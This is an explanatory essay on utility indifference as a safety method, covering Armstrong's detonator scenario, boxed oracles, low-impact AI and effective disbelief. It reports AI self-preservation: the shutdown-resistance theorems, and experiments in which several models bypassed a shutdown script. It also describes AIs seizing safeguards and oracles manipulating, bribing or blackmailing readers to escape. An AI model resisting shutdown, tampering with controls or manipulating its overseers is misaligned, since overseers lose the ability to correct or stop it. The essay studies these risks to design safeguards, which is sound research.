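# Utility indifference: making an AI ignore an outcome, and getting information from a constrained AI

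## Why an AI would interfere with its own safeguards

Utility indifference is a method for making an artificial intelligence (AI) ignore how a chosen event turns out. The designers change the AI's goals so that it neither gains nor loses from either outcome, and leave its other goals alone. Stuart Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, worked the method out for an AI kept next to explosives that a person would set off if the AI turned against humanity. He later applied it to the problem of getting answers from a powerful AI without giving it a reason to manipulate whoever reads them. The subject is mostly theory. Its agents are mathematical stand-ins for AI systems, and they simply pick the action that scores best by their own standard.

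### Utility, expected utility and conditional expectation

That standard is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible course of the world. Words like "prefers" and "cares" are shorthand here. An agent prefers one outcome to another if its function assigns the first a higher number. The agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so it compares actions by their average, or expected, utility. This is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the action.

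The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 to her in any weather, because she stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5, so she should take it.

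A conditional expectation is the same kind of average, taken only over the cases in which some condition holds. Suppose the umbrella example also includes a weather forecast. Half the time the forecast is "dry", and it still rains on one in five of those days. The other half it is "wet", and it always rains. The overall chance of rain is still 0.6. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 given a dry forecast, and 0 given a wet one. The overall expectation is always the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each condition is, so here it is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, as before.

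Now suppose the walker had a machine that controlled the clouds. With her umbrella, she would have no reason to use it, because she gets 5 whether it rains or not. She is indifferent to rain in the sense used below, meaning that her expected utility is the same whether or not it rains, so she gains nothing by changing the probability of rain. Without the umbrella, each percentage point off the chance of rain would add 0.1 to her expected utility, so she would use the machine as long as running it took away less than that per point.

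An AI that expects more utility if a shutdown button stays unpressed has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing it, just as a walker without an umbrella has a reason to prevent rain. Unlike the walker, who can't control the weather, the AI might be able to interfere with the button.

The size of the utilities matters as well as their order. Adding the same amount to every outcome's utility never changes which action is best, but adding it to only some outcomes can. Armstrong's correction uses this by adding a constant to the utility of the worlds in which the event went one way, so that their average matches the average of the others.

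### Why most goals give a reason to stay switched on

The argument so far does not assume that the AI has a survival instinct. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, even a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains why it would resist being turned off. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess should keep itself on. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper about a robot that can disable its own off switch, gives the same explanation. A robot that maximises expected utility has an incentive to stay on because it can't achieve any of its objectives once it is off.

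Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) makes the argument precise. It considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Each choice changes only the probability of a press. The first theorem shows that, under fairly mild conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. One of the conditions is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering, not about tampering itself. The second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer either that the button be pressed or that it not be. The third shows that a patient agent will accept losses now to influence the button later, and that the more patient it is, the greater the losses it will accept.

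This worry applies only to agents that understand their situation and can do something about it. Thornley's counterexample is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that doesn't know anyone could switch it off and couldn't stop them if it did.

David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the argument that AIs would resist shutdown needs much more support than its defenders have given. An AI may have many goals at once, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, could count against self-preservation. Staying on could therefore help with one goal without being best for the whole set. This is a fair point, and it is strongest against the claim Thorstad is targeting, that AIs would resist shutdown even when their actions were leading to the end of humanity, because that outcome would be very bad for many goals.

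Thorstad also looks at the experiments. In the most thorough one he found, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The three models he considers the most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got past the script and answered further questions between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. A DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening.

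Thorstad reads this as weak evidence for a general tendency, and that seems right. The models had a task to finish and unclear instructions about what should come first, and most of the resistance went away once the instructions were clear. But the results don't show that the reasoning in Thornley's theorems is wrong, because nobody knows whether these models have anything like a stable utility function. The argument for self-protection is probably best treated as conditional. If an AI can serve its goals better by staying on, and it can reach the off switch, then it has a reason to interfere with it. Armstrong's proposal is a precaution for people who can't rule that out.

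### The person with the detonator

In Armstrong's scenario, the designers don't fully know what motivates their AI. They want it to cooperate with humanity, but if it won't, they want to destroy it before it defects, meaning before it turns on people and tries to take over. So they pack explosives around it and have someone ready to detonate them at the first sign of trouble.

But this safeguard gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong expected that a supremely intelligent AI would find this only slightly harder than defecting in the first place.

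In a hypothetical example, the AI's utility function assigns 100 to a successful takeover, 50 to continued cooperation and 0 to a failed attempt. If the AI seizes the detonator before defecting, it fails 2% of the time, because the plan has more steps. If it defects without seizing the detonator, the plan itself fails only 1% of the time, but the explosives go off in 99% of the remaining cases.

| What the AI does | Chance of takeover | Chance of explosion | Expected utility if an explosion counts as 0 | Expected utility if an explosion counts as 100 |
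|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 0% | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| Seizes the detonator, then defects | 98% | 0% | 98 | 98 |
| Defects and leaves the detonator alone | about 1% | about 98% | about 1 | 99 |

If the AI values an explosion at 0, it does much better by seizing the detonator than by ignoring it. If it values an explosion at 100, the same as a takeover, it does slightly better by ignoring the detonator, and the explosives then destroy it about 98% of the time. The AI still defects in the last column, so indifference hasn't made it friendly, but the safeguard works because the AI no longer has a reason to attack it.

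Armstrong argues that the designers of a real AI couldn't simply set the value of destruction equal to the value of defection. The table has a row for defection with a number next to it, but a real AI would have neither, and the designers would need to know exactly what utility the AI gives to defection. If they knew that, they would set it to zero or minus infinity and wouldn't need a detonator. They want one only because the utility function is too complicated for them to follow, and because "defection" is too complicated an idea for them to pick out in it. There is also no reason to think that all the ways of defecting have the same value, so a single number for destruction couldn't match them all.

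His solution avoids the need to describe defection. The designers choose a physical event that is easy to identify, such as the result of a quantum measurement, and arrange for one result to set off the explosives with very high probability. Then they make the AI indifferent to the result. They don't have to understand the rest of the utility function, but they do need to be able to access and change it. This is a large assumption. Thornley points out that the most capable current systems are produced by automated trial and error, and that even the engineers who oversee this process have little idea what goes on inside the systems.

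### Other ways to restrain an AI

Explosives are a crude safeguard, and they only help after something has gone wrong. Much of the later work on indifference concerns AIs that people restrict from the start and then try to put to some use.

A boxed AI is confined so that it can affect the world only through a specified output channel. The box could be, for example, a sealed computer with a single screen and no network connection. Boxing is attractive because it limits what the AI can reach and doesn't depend on what the AI is trying to do, so it might hold even if the designers got the AI's goals badly wrong.

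An oracle is a boxed AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The main early study, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), examines ways to control such a system, including physical security and checks on its accuracy, and the difficulty of programming it to do nothing except answer. The paper also considers the weaknesses of the people asking the questions, whom an oracle might exploit through social engineering. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. According to the wiki entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was more doubtful. He argued that finding correct answers among incorrect ones is itself a kind of goal, and that more computing power would serve it, so an oracle could have a reason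 to turn everything outside its box into computers.

A low-impact AI is one that is penalized for changing the world more than a small amount. The penalty is meant to make ordinary goals safer to give to a very powerful system, which might otherwise filter spam by shutting down the internet. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's utility as U = u − μR, where u is the ordinary goal, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They want u to have an upper limit that the AI can easily get close to, and R to have none, because otherwise the AI might accept an enormous penalty in return for an even bigger gain. They measure impact by comparing the world with the AI running to the world in which it was never turned on. One version takes a list of millions or billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing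 numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and measures how much the AI changes the probabilities of their possible values. An AI that took over the world would presumably change many of these probabilities.

### The trouble with answers

All of these restrictions deliberately leave the AI some way to affect the world, because an AI with no effect would be useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even an AI in a perfect box can affect the world through its answers. It might trick its users, bribe or blackmail them, pretend to be benevolent, or give advice whose slow effects end in its release. A low-impact AI faces a penalty for such influence, but its designers want at least one of its outputs to matter, and any exception they make for that output also gives the AI a way to influence the world.

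Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case. Their oracle chooses one output from a list, at least one output on the list eventually leads to its escape, and escape earns the highest possible reward. A capable oracle then picks an output that leads to escape, whatever the question was. They chose this assumption because nobody knows how easily an AI could talk its way out, and a design that is safe under the worst assumption should be safe under milder ones. They mention only thin evidence that an AI could do this. In informal games, one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another to let it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. An AI might be more persuasive than those players.

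One response is to switch the oracle off permanently before anyone reads its answer. The oracle then has no reason to manipulate the reader, but it also has no reason to answer correctly. The designers need an oracle that benefits from answering correctly but not from having its answer read. This is the same problem as the detonator, with a reader in place of the explosives. Indifference offers a similar solution, for example by rewarding the oracle only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer.

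Whether that works depends on what exactly an AI ignores when its designers make it indifferent to an event, given that it still knows about the event and may still care about everything around it. It also depends on how ignoring the event helps people get true and useful information from a system they don't trust.

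## How the utility function is changed

Since the designers can't supply the value of an explosion, Armstrong gives a rule that calculates it from whatever utility function the AI already has. The rule compares worlds where an event went one way with worlds that had exactly the same past but where the event went the other way.

### Sorting the worlds

A world here is a complete course of events, including everything that happens after the AI makes its choices. The AI starts with a probability for each world and a utility function, u. X is an event with two possible results. In the detonator case, X is a measurement connected to the explosives. The result X = 1 has probability p and sets them off, while X = 0 has probability 1 − p and does not. Some worlds don't contain the event. For example, no measurement takes place if the AI dismantles the equipment beforehand.

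Armstrong sorts the worlds that contain X into classes. Two worlds belong to the same class, E, if they have the same history up to X, including what the AI did and who was sitting by the detonator. They can differ only in the result of the measurement and in what happens afterwards. He then splits each class into E1, the worlds where X = 1, and E0, the worlds where X = 0.

Each part can contain a huge number of worlds, because a lot can happen after a measurement. So the method needs a value for a whole set of worlds. For any set S, U(S) is the average utility of the worlds in S, calculated by summing each world's utility times its probability and dividing by the total probability of S. This is a conditional expectation, like the walker's expected utility given a dry forecast.

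In this notation, a utility function is indifferent between two sets, S and T, that have no worlds in common if U(S) = U(T).

Armstrong's new utility function, v, has three parts:

- In worlds where X never happens, v = u.
- In the worlds of E0, v = u.
- In the worlds of E1, v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

Only worlds where X = 1 change in utility, and all the worlds in the same E1 change by the same amount. Subtracting U(E1) removes the average value of E1, and adding U(E0) replaces it with the average value of E0. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) uses a correction of the same two-term form for an agent with a stop button. One term compensates the agent for the utility it loses when someone presses the button. The other stops the agent from considering, before a press, the utility it could get afterwards.

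### Why the probability drops out

A short calculation proves that the correction works. Let U(S) and V(S) be the averages of u and v over a set S. The correction doesn't change utilities in E0, so V(E0) = U(E0). It adds the constant U(E0) − U(E1) to the utility of every world in E1, so V(E1) = U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0). Therefore V(E0) = V(E1), which is Armstrong's Proposition 2.2.

His Theorem 2.3 draws the practical conclusion that an agent maximising v will make the same decisions before X whatever the value of p. To see why, suppose that an action leads to some class E. The expected value of v is then

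p × V(E1) + (1 − p) × V(E0) = p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0).

The probability p no longer appears in this expression. If an action could lead to several classes, its expected utility is an average of terms like this one, plus the ordinary utility of any worlds in which X never happens. None of these depends on p, so p can't affect which action has the highest expected utility.

What the AI learns before X happens will rule out some worlds, but the averages will still match. All the worlds in a class look exactly the same until X, so any observation before then rules out either the whole class or none of it. The AI therefore can't rule out part of E1 while keeping all of E0, which might have made the averages differ.

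### The detonator again

Suppose the AI has two options. It can ignore the detonator and carry out its plan, which leads to the measurement X. The explosives then destroy the AI with probability 0.99, for a utility of 0, and it survives with probability 0.01, for a utility of 100. Or it can disarm the explosives first, so that X never happens. Disarming works with probability 0.8, for a utility of 100, and otherwise the AI gets 0.

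Under u, ignoring the detonator is worth 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1, and disarming the explosives is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the AI disarms them.

The correction treats the worlds in which the AI ignored the detonator as a single class, with U(E1) = 0 and U(E0) = 100. Being destroyed is therefore worth 0 − 0 + 100 = 100 under v, and ignoring the detonator is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 100 = 100. Disarming is still worth 80, because it leads only to worlds without X, whose utility is the same under v. So the AI ignores the detonator, and 99 times out of 100 the explosives destroy it.

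With the original utility function, the AI would leave the detonator alone only if the chance of an explosion were below 20%. With the new one, leaving it alone is worth 100 at any value of p, so the designers can make the explosives as reliable as they like, short of complete certainty, without giving the AI a reason to disarm them.

In the discussion thread *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher* on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong stresses that his method resets the value of a successful explosion to that of an unsuccessful one, and not the other way round. The AI then behaves as if the explosion will fail, although it knows that it probably won't. If the designers instead lowered the value of being spared to match the value of being destroyed, the AI would also be indifferent between the two, but ignoring the detonator would be worth 0 and disarming it 80, so the AI would disarm it.

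### Averages, not single worlds

In the example, every world in which the AI is destroyed ends up with the same utility as every world in which it is spared, but only because the example is so simple. Suppose the explosives are unreliable, so that when X = 1 the AI has a 1% chance of surviving and getting 100. Then U(E1) is 1 instead of 0, and the correction adds 99 to every world in E1. Within E1, destruction is worth 99 and survival is worth 199. Their weighted average is 0.99 × 99 + 0.01 × 199 = 100, which matches E0.

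Before the measurement, the AI gains nothing by disabling the explosives. Doing so would create a different history, and therefore a different class with its own correction. In that class the AI would survive and get 100 whatever the result, so the correction would be zero and the average would still be 100. Once the measurement has come out as 1, however, the AI would much rather survive (199) than not (99), so the designers would want the explosion to follow the measurement very quickly.

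A correction that matches average utilities can fail if the sets of worlds being averaged are too broad. Armstrong first proposed putting all the worlds with X = 1 in one set and all the worlds with X = 0 in another, then matching the two averages. Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information could make the averages differ again. Armstrong later illustrated the problem with an AI that may or may not have a backup copy. If it has a backup, it gets a utility of 2 whether or not it is blown up. If it has no backup, it gets 2 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. All four cases are equally likely.

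| World | Original utility | With one correction for all histories | With a correction for each history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, no explosion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup, explosion | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| No backup, no explosion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No backup, explosion | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The average utility is 2 without an explosion and 1 with one, so a single correction adds 1 to both explosion worlds. This works as long as the AI doesn't know whether it has a backup, because the average is then 2 either way. If it learns that it has no backup, an explosion is worth 1 and survival is worth 2, so it has a reason to stop the explosion. If it learns that it has a backup, an explosion is worth 3, so it has a reason to cause one.

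The solution is to sort worlds by their whole history up to X. That history includes whether the AI has a backup, so worlds with a backup and worlds without one belong to different classes. The first class needs no correction, and the second needs a correction of 2. The AI then remains indifferent whatever it learns about its backup.

Matching worlds by history avoids having to match them one by one. Worlds go on diverging after X, and there is no sensible way to decide which world with a surviving AI corresponds to a particular world where the explosives destroyed it. Matching by history is enough, because anything the AI learns after X comes too late to affect what it does about X beforehand.

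Another option would be to keep the single correction and recalculate it whenever the AI learned something. Armstrong rejected this because the AI's utility function would keep changing. Someone who controlled what the AI learned could lead it through a series of trades that each looked good to it at the time but together left it worse off. The AI might also avoid learning things if ignorance gave it a more convenient correction. With a separate class for each history, v includes all the corrections from the start and stays the same.

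### Working with rough classes

Neither people nor the AI could list every possible history of the world, but Armstrong's Lemma 3.1 shows that rough groupings can still be useful. For any collection of classes, let S1 be all their worlds with X = 1 and S0 all those with X = 0. Once v has the right correction for each class, V(S1) = V(S0), so the averages also match for the collection.

The proof depends on X being independent of everything that came before it. The probability of X = 1 is then p in every class, so a class that makes up a third of S1 also makes up a third of S0. The averages already match within each class, and each class has the same weight in S0 and S1, so the overall averages match.

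Independence matters because, without it, the AI can be indifferent to X within each class and still value S1 and S0 differently. Suppose there are two equally likely classes and, under v, one is worth 100 and the other 0, however X turns out. If the chance of X = 1 is 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second, then the first class makes up 90% of S1 but only 10% of S0, so V(S1) is 90 and V(S0) is 10.

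The lemma lets the AI start with a rough correction and refine it later. If it can't yet tell two histories apart, it can treat them as one class. When it later realises it values them differently, it can give each its own correction, and its earlier calculation for the two together will still be right. The backup example shows this, since the average value of an explosion is 2 in both corrected columns. The rough correction causes trouble only if the AI keeps using it after finding out about its backup.

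Armstrong also suggests using the lemma as a safety check. If people have a cruder version of the AI's utility function that they can understand, they can sort worlds as finely as they are able and see whether the averages match. If they don't, the correction is faulty. But passing this check isn't very strong evidence that the correction is right, because the faulty correction in the backup example would also pass if the people checking didn't think to separate the worlds with a backup from those without one.

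### Why a quantum event

Most everyday random events would be a poor choice for X. People give a tossed coin a 50% chance of landing heads mostly because they don't know its exact speed and spin. An AI that could measure these might know how the coin would land while it was still in the air. The probability of X would then change as the AI learned more, and would differ from one history to another.

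Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement, such as checking whether a particular atom decays within a given minute, because the probability of the outcome should stay the same however much the AI learns. He says a coin toss in a chaotic environment might also work.

His second reason is to avoid dividing by zero. U(E0) is a total divided by the probability of E0. If the AI worked out before the event that X = 0 was impossible, both numbers would be zero and the correction would be undefined. Depending on how the software was written, it might crash or carry on with a meaningless number. This is also why the designers can't simply make the explosion certain. The correction gets the value of an explosion from worlds without one, so those worlds have to remain possible, even if extremely unlikely.

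By using a quantum event, the designers also avoid some difficult definitions. In *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, one commenter worries that the designers would have to define a particular person, and what it means for that person to blow up the AI. Armstrong answers that they wouldn't have to define either, because they make the AI indifferent to one particular measurement in one particular device. The AI ignores the explosives only because that measurement sets them off.

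A later post, *Trapping AIs via utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2012), defended the method against several objections. In the comments, HonoreDB pointed out a simpler way to make an AI ignore X, which is to give every world with X = 1 the same fixed utility. Any number will do as long as the AI can't affect the probability of X. But if the number is lower than the utility the AI expects from X = 0, and the AI later discovers that it can affect the probability by influencing quantum events, it will go to enormous lengths to make X = 0 more likely. HonoreDB feared that an AI with the full correction might replace it with this simpler version while it still believed that X was beyond its control, and might later change its mind and turn the universe into a machine for influencing quantum events.

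Armstrong answered that this could happen to any utility function. An AI with a false belief might simplify its goals in a way that seems harmless, then find out later that the simplified goals aren't equivalent to the old ones. That seems right, and HonoreDB's example also shows the purpose of the full correction. An AI that kept v and learned to control the measurement would gain nothing by controlling it, because p drops out of its calculations. The fixed probability keeps those calculations correct.

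### Can anyone edit the utility function?

In the 2012 comments, Armstrong says that designers can implement the method if they can identify the event X and modify the AI's utility function. The quantum measurement meets the first requirement, so critics have focused on the second.

Some of them thought the idea defeats itself, because designers who don't know the AI's utility function can't correct it, and designers who do know it can check whether it favours good outcomes and don't need a correction.

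This objection rests on a confusion between knowing what a function is and knowing what it will lead to. The rules that decide who has won a game of chess fit on a single page, but nobody knows what perfect play looks like. Similarly, designers might have access to a utility function without being able to predict which worlds an AI would bring about by maximising it. To apply the correction, they need two averages for each class, but they don't need to know why one world scores higher than another. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make this a defining feature of the whole family of methods, which they describe as relatively simple manipulations that people could carry out on a reward too complex for them to understand fully.

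A better objection, from a commenter called Dmytry, was that a capable AI may never calculate expected utilities at all. He imagined a chess program that values a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −1, but can search only ten moves ahead. Early in the game it finds no win within ten moves, so it adopts a substitute goal, such as having more pieces than its opponent ten moves from now. It pursues that goal without working out how each move affects its chances of winning. Nobody could make it indifferent between two moves by setting their expected utilities equal, because the program doesn't calculate them.

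Armstrong replied that the designers should change the program's final goal and leave it to find its own strategy. Suppose they want it to be indifferent to its third move. They choose a default for that move. Whatever the program plays, they subtract the expected utility of the move it played and add the expected utility of the default. The program might then work out that the first three moves no longer matter, and start trying to win pieces from the fourth move on. It could do this without calculating either expected utility.

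Dmytry objected that the new goal was much harder to define than the original. The original was a simple rule for who had won, which a program could apply to any finished game. The new one depended on what the program itself expected to achieve after each possible move. Armstrong answered that this was no more self-referential than any planning in which an agent has to predict its own future actions. Dmytry also thought that an AI efficient enough to be dangerous would have dropped such calculations long ago. He compared the proposal to editing the laws of particle physics to make the clouds pink in graphics software.

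Dmytry has the stronger argument, at least for real systems. Armstrong shows that an AI could sometimes act on the correction without calculating it, but in general someone has to supply the averages, and mistakes can matter. In the detonator example, the right correction is 100. If the designers estimated it at 70, ignoring the detonator would be worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 70 = 70.3, and the AI would go back to disarming the explosives, which is worth 80. The correction has to be at least about 80 to prevent this, but if it were more than 100, the AI would prefer an explosion to being spared.

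The designers don't need to know the true averages. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that when the AI's model differs from the real world, the calculations should use the AI's model. The AI chooses its actions by its own estimates, so a correction based on more accurate ones could leave it with a reason to tamper. But this requires the designers to get the estimates from the AI they are trying to control.

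From the start, Armstrong thought people would probably be unable to sort the possible worlds into classes and that the AI would be much better at it. But he also thought giving the AI the job could be dangerous, especially if it was improving itself and its understanding of the world at the same time. He hoped the correction was simple enough to keep as a separate component, attached to the utility function in a way that people could check. That might work for an AI built around an explicit utility function, but a system that learned its behaviour through training may have no such function.

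## Acting as if an outcome were impossible

The 2010 correction needs two averages for every history, which perhaps only the AI can supply. HonoreDB's shortcut avoids them by giving the agent a fixed reward, c, whenever the event happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent rewarded this way behaves as if the event could never happen, even though it knows how likely the event is. They call this effective disbelief.

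### Events the agent can't influence

The proof only covers events whose probability the agent can't change. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an agent that observes and then acts in each of a fixed number of turns. Its history is the list of everything it has observed and done. A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible history. The reward, R, depends on the complete history.

For an event Z, I_Z is the probability that Z happened, given a complete history. It is 1 if the history shows that Z happened, 0 if it shows that Z didn't, and between 0 and 1 if the history doesn't settle whether Z happened.

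An event is unriggable if, after any history, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. The agent can learn about such an event but can't affect it. Otherwise, the event is riggable. Suppose a sealed envelope contains the result of yesterday's coin toss. If the agent opens the envelope, its estimate of the probability of heads will change from 1/2 to either 0 or 1. Both changes are equally likely, so looking doesn't change the probability on average, and the result is unriggable.

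An agent can rig a person's decision to press a shutdown button if it can talk to that person or block the way to the button. This is another reason for Armstrong to use a quantum measurement in the detonator, because persuasion has no effect on whether an atom decays.

### Betting against heads

Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin and offers the agent a bet in which it wins 1 on tails and loses 100 on heads. An ordinary agent refuses, because the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49.5. An agent that is certain of tails accepts, because it expects to win 1.

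Another agent knows the coin is fair but gets a fixed reward of c on heads, whatever it has bet. Refusing is worth 0.5c + 0.5 × 0, and accepting is worth 0.5c + 0.5 × 1. Accepting is better by 0.5, so this agent accepts too. It would still accept if the loss were a million, because the loss comes only on heads, when its reward is fixed. As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, both agents will bet on tails at any odds.

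Their Theorem 13 says that this holds in general. An agent that maximises R while treating an unriggable event Z as impossible will behave in the same way as an agent with accurate beliefs that maximises

R′ = I_Z × c + (1 − I_Z) × R.

To prove this, start with the agent that treats Z as impossible. It multiplies the probability of each complete history, h, by the chance that Z didn't happen in it, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If it follows policy π, its expected reward is

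D(π) = Σ R(h) × (1 − I_Z(h)) × P(h | π) ÷ Σ (1 − I_Z(h)) × P(h | π),

where both sums run over all complete histories. The bottom sum is just the probability that Z doesn't happen. If q is the probability of Z given what the agent has seen so far, the bottom sum is 1 − q, and the top sum is therefore (1 − q) × D(π).

The agent with accurate beliefs gets c with probability q, and the rest of its expected reward is that same top sum. Its total is

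q × c + (1 − q) × D(π).

Because Z is unriggable, q is the same for every policy, so the choice of policy affects neither q × c nor the multiplier 1 − q. The policy with the highest D(π) therefore also has the highest total, and the two agents make the same choice. The only other requirement is that q is less than 1, so that Z might not happen.

The value of c doesn't matter here, but as HonoreDB warned, it would matter if the agent could influence the event. Once the agent has accepted the bet, tails is worth 1 to it, so it would try to bring about tails if c were 0 and heads if c were 5.

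Effective disbelief can also make an agent more careful. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, a robot at a concert behaves as if a person will always check customers' IDs, although a person checks them only 1% of the time.

### Trading probabilities for utilities

Changing what an agent wants can have the same effect as changing what it believes, because its actions depend on both and different combinations can lead to the same choice. The post *utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives the example of two donors, April and Autumn, who both switch to funding AI alignment research. April has changed her mind about the facts and Autumn about morality, but both now value the research at a billion lives. They make the same donations, so nobody could tell from their behaviour which of them had changed her beliefs.

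*Utility vs Probability*, a post that brings together several of these methods, shows how to make the exchange exact. Suppose the designers want an AI to act as if the odds of an event X were twice what they are. Instead of changing its beliefs, they can double all its utilities in the worlds where X happens. This works because the difference in expected utility between two actions is

P(X) × (their difference if X happens) + P(not X) × (their difference if it doesn't).

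Doubling P(X) has the same effect on this sum as doubling the difference it multiplies. The new probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1, but rescaling never changes which action ranks first.

For example, a bet on a fair coin might win 30 on tails and lose 20 on heads. It is worth 5 on average, so the agent accepts. If the agent thought heads was twice as likely as tails, the bet would be worth 1/3 × 30 − 2/3 × 20, or about −3.3, so it would refuse. If it knew the coin was fair but its utilities on heads were doubled, the bet would be worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 40 = −5, so it would also refuse.

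Effective disbelief is the extreme case, in which the designers multiply by zero instead of two. All the worlds where the event happens then have the same utility, so the AI acts as if their probability were zero.

A commenter on *Utility vs Probability* worked out some limits to this exchange. The AI's real beliefs must give some probability to every world it is supposed to act on, because no utility is large enough to make up for a probability of zero. The utility function must also be able to treat the worlds differently. If it depends only on final outcomes, and the same outcomes can occur with or without X, it may be impossible to scale up the utilities in one case and not the other. Changing probabilities to imitate a change in utilities fails more often. If different actions are best under two utility functions in the same world, changing that world's probability won't make an agent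 with one function behave like an agent with the other, unless the probability goes to zero.

### Changing the AI's beliefs instead

In a 2010 LessWrong discussion of Armstrong's method, a commenter suggested editing the AI's prior, the probabilities it starts with, instead of its utility function. The commenter reasoned that an AI with the 2010 correction would act as if the measurement were certain to come out as 0, so the designers could simply make it believe that.

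Let S0 be the set of worlds where the measurement comes out as 0, and S1 the set where it comes out as 1. The commenter's rule gives each world w a new probability:

- For w in S0, the new probability is P(w) × P(S0 or S1) ÷ P(S0).
- For w in S1, the new probability is 0.

The multiplier in the first line moves all of S1's lost probability to S0. In the detonator example, the chance of an explosion is 0.99, so the multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. If the AI ignores the detonator, it now calculates its chance of survival as 0.01 × 100 = 1. Ignoring the detonator is therefore worth 100, while disarming the explosives is still worth 80, so the AI ignores the detonator, as it does with the 2010 correction.

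The same holds for any set of options. An action that leads to a class of worlds E has an expected utility of U(E0) under the edited prior, because the worlds in E1 have probability zero and the worlds in E0 keep their relative probabilities. The 2010 correction also gives U(E0).

This match depends on the event being independent of everything before it, as a quantum measurement should be. A train delay, for example, can depend on the weather. Suppose the chance of snow tonight is 50%, and the train is late 90% of the time after snow and 10% of the time otherwise. An agent that is certain the train will be on time will lower its estimate of the chance of snow to 10% and leave its boots at home. An agent that gets a fixed reward for late trains will do the same, because only one in ten of the worlds with a punctual train has snow. The 2010 correction compares each history with itself, so it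 leaves the chance of snow at 50%, and the agent might well take its boots. Depending on the method, making an agent disregard an event can therefore also make it disregard the event's causes.

Armstrong agreed that editing the prior would have the same effect in the detonator case, but he didn't like making the AI believe something false. A superintelligence might work out that people had tampered with its prior, and why. It might then conclude that the tampering made it less effective. Since it would still prefer not to be blown up, it might try to restore its original prior.

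Armstrong also worried about what would happen after an event the AI had thought impossible. This doesn't matter much if the event destroys the AI, but it does in milder cases, such as when an oracle's answer reaches its readers. An AI updates its beliefs by dropping the worlds that its observations rule out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If the measurement comes out as 1, the remaining worlds all have a probability of zero, so rescaling means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong thought it was probably not healthy for an AI to know that an impossible event had just happened. This seems to be the stronger of his two reasons, because it doesn't depend on guessing how a superintelligence would react to tampering.

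### What the AI wants afterwards

With a fixed reward, the AI's beliefs stay accurate after the event, but it has no preferences left. Every world in which Z happened is worth c, so nothing the AI does can change its reward. The 2010 correction instead adds the same amount to every world in a class, which preserves the differences in value between them.

The contrast shows in the case of the unreliable explosives, where the measurement has come out as 1 but the AI still has a 1% chance of surviving.

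| Method | Beliefs after the measurement | Utility if destroyed | Utility if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prior | Undefined | 0 | 100 |
| Fixed reward | Accurate | c | c |
| 2010 correction | Accurate | 99 | 199 |

For explosives, a fixed reward has the advantage that the AI doesn't mind being destroyed even after it has seen the result, so the explosion doesn't have to follow the measurement as quickly. A fixed reward also suits any AI whose work ends once the event happens, such as an oracle that someone switches off after reading its answer.

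A fixed reward is a poor choice for an AI that has to keep working after the event. Suppose the event is a signal that pauses a factory robot for an hour. With a fixed reward, the robot would have no reason to start work again after the pause or to avoid hitting someone. With the 2010 correction, it would be indifferent to the signal beforehand and would go back to its job afterwards.

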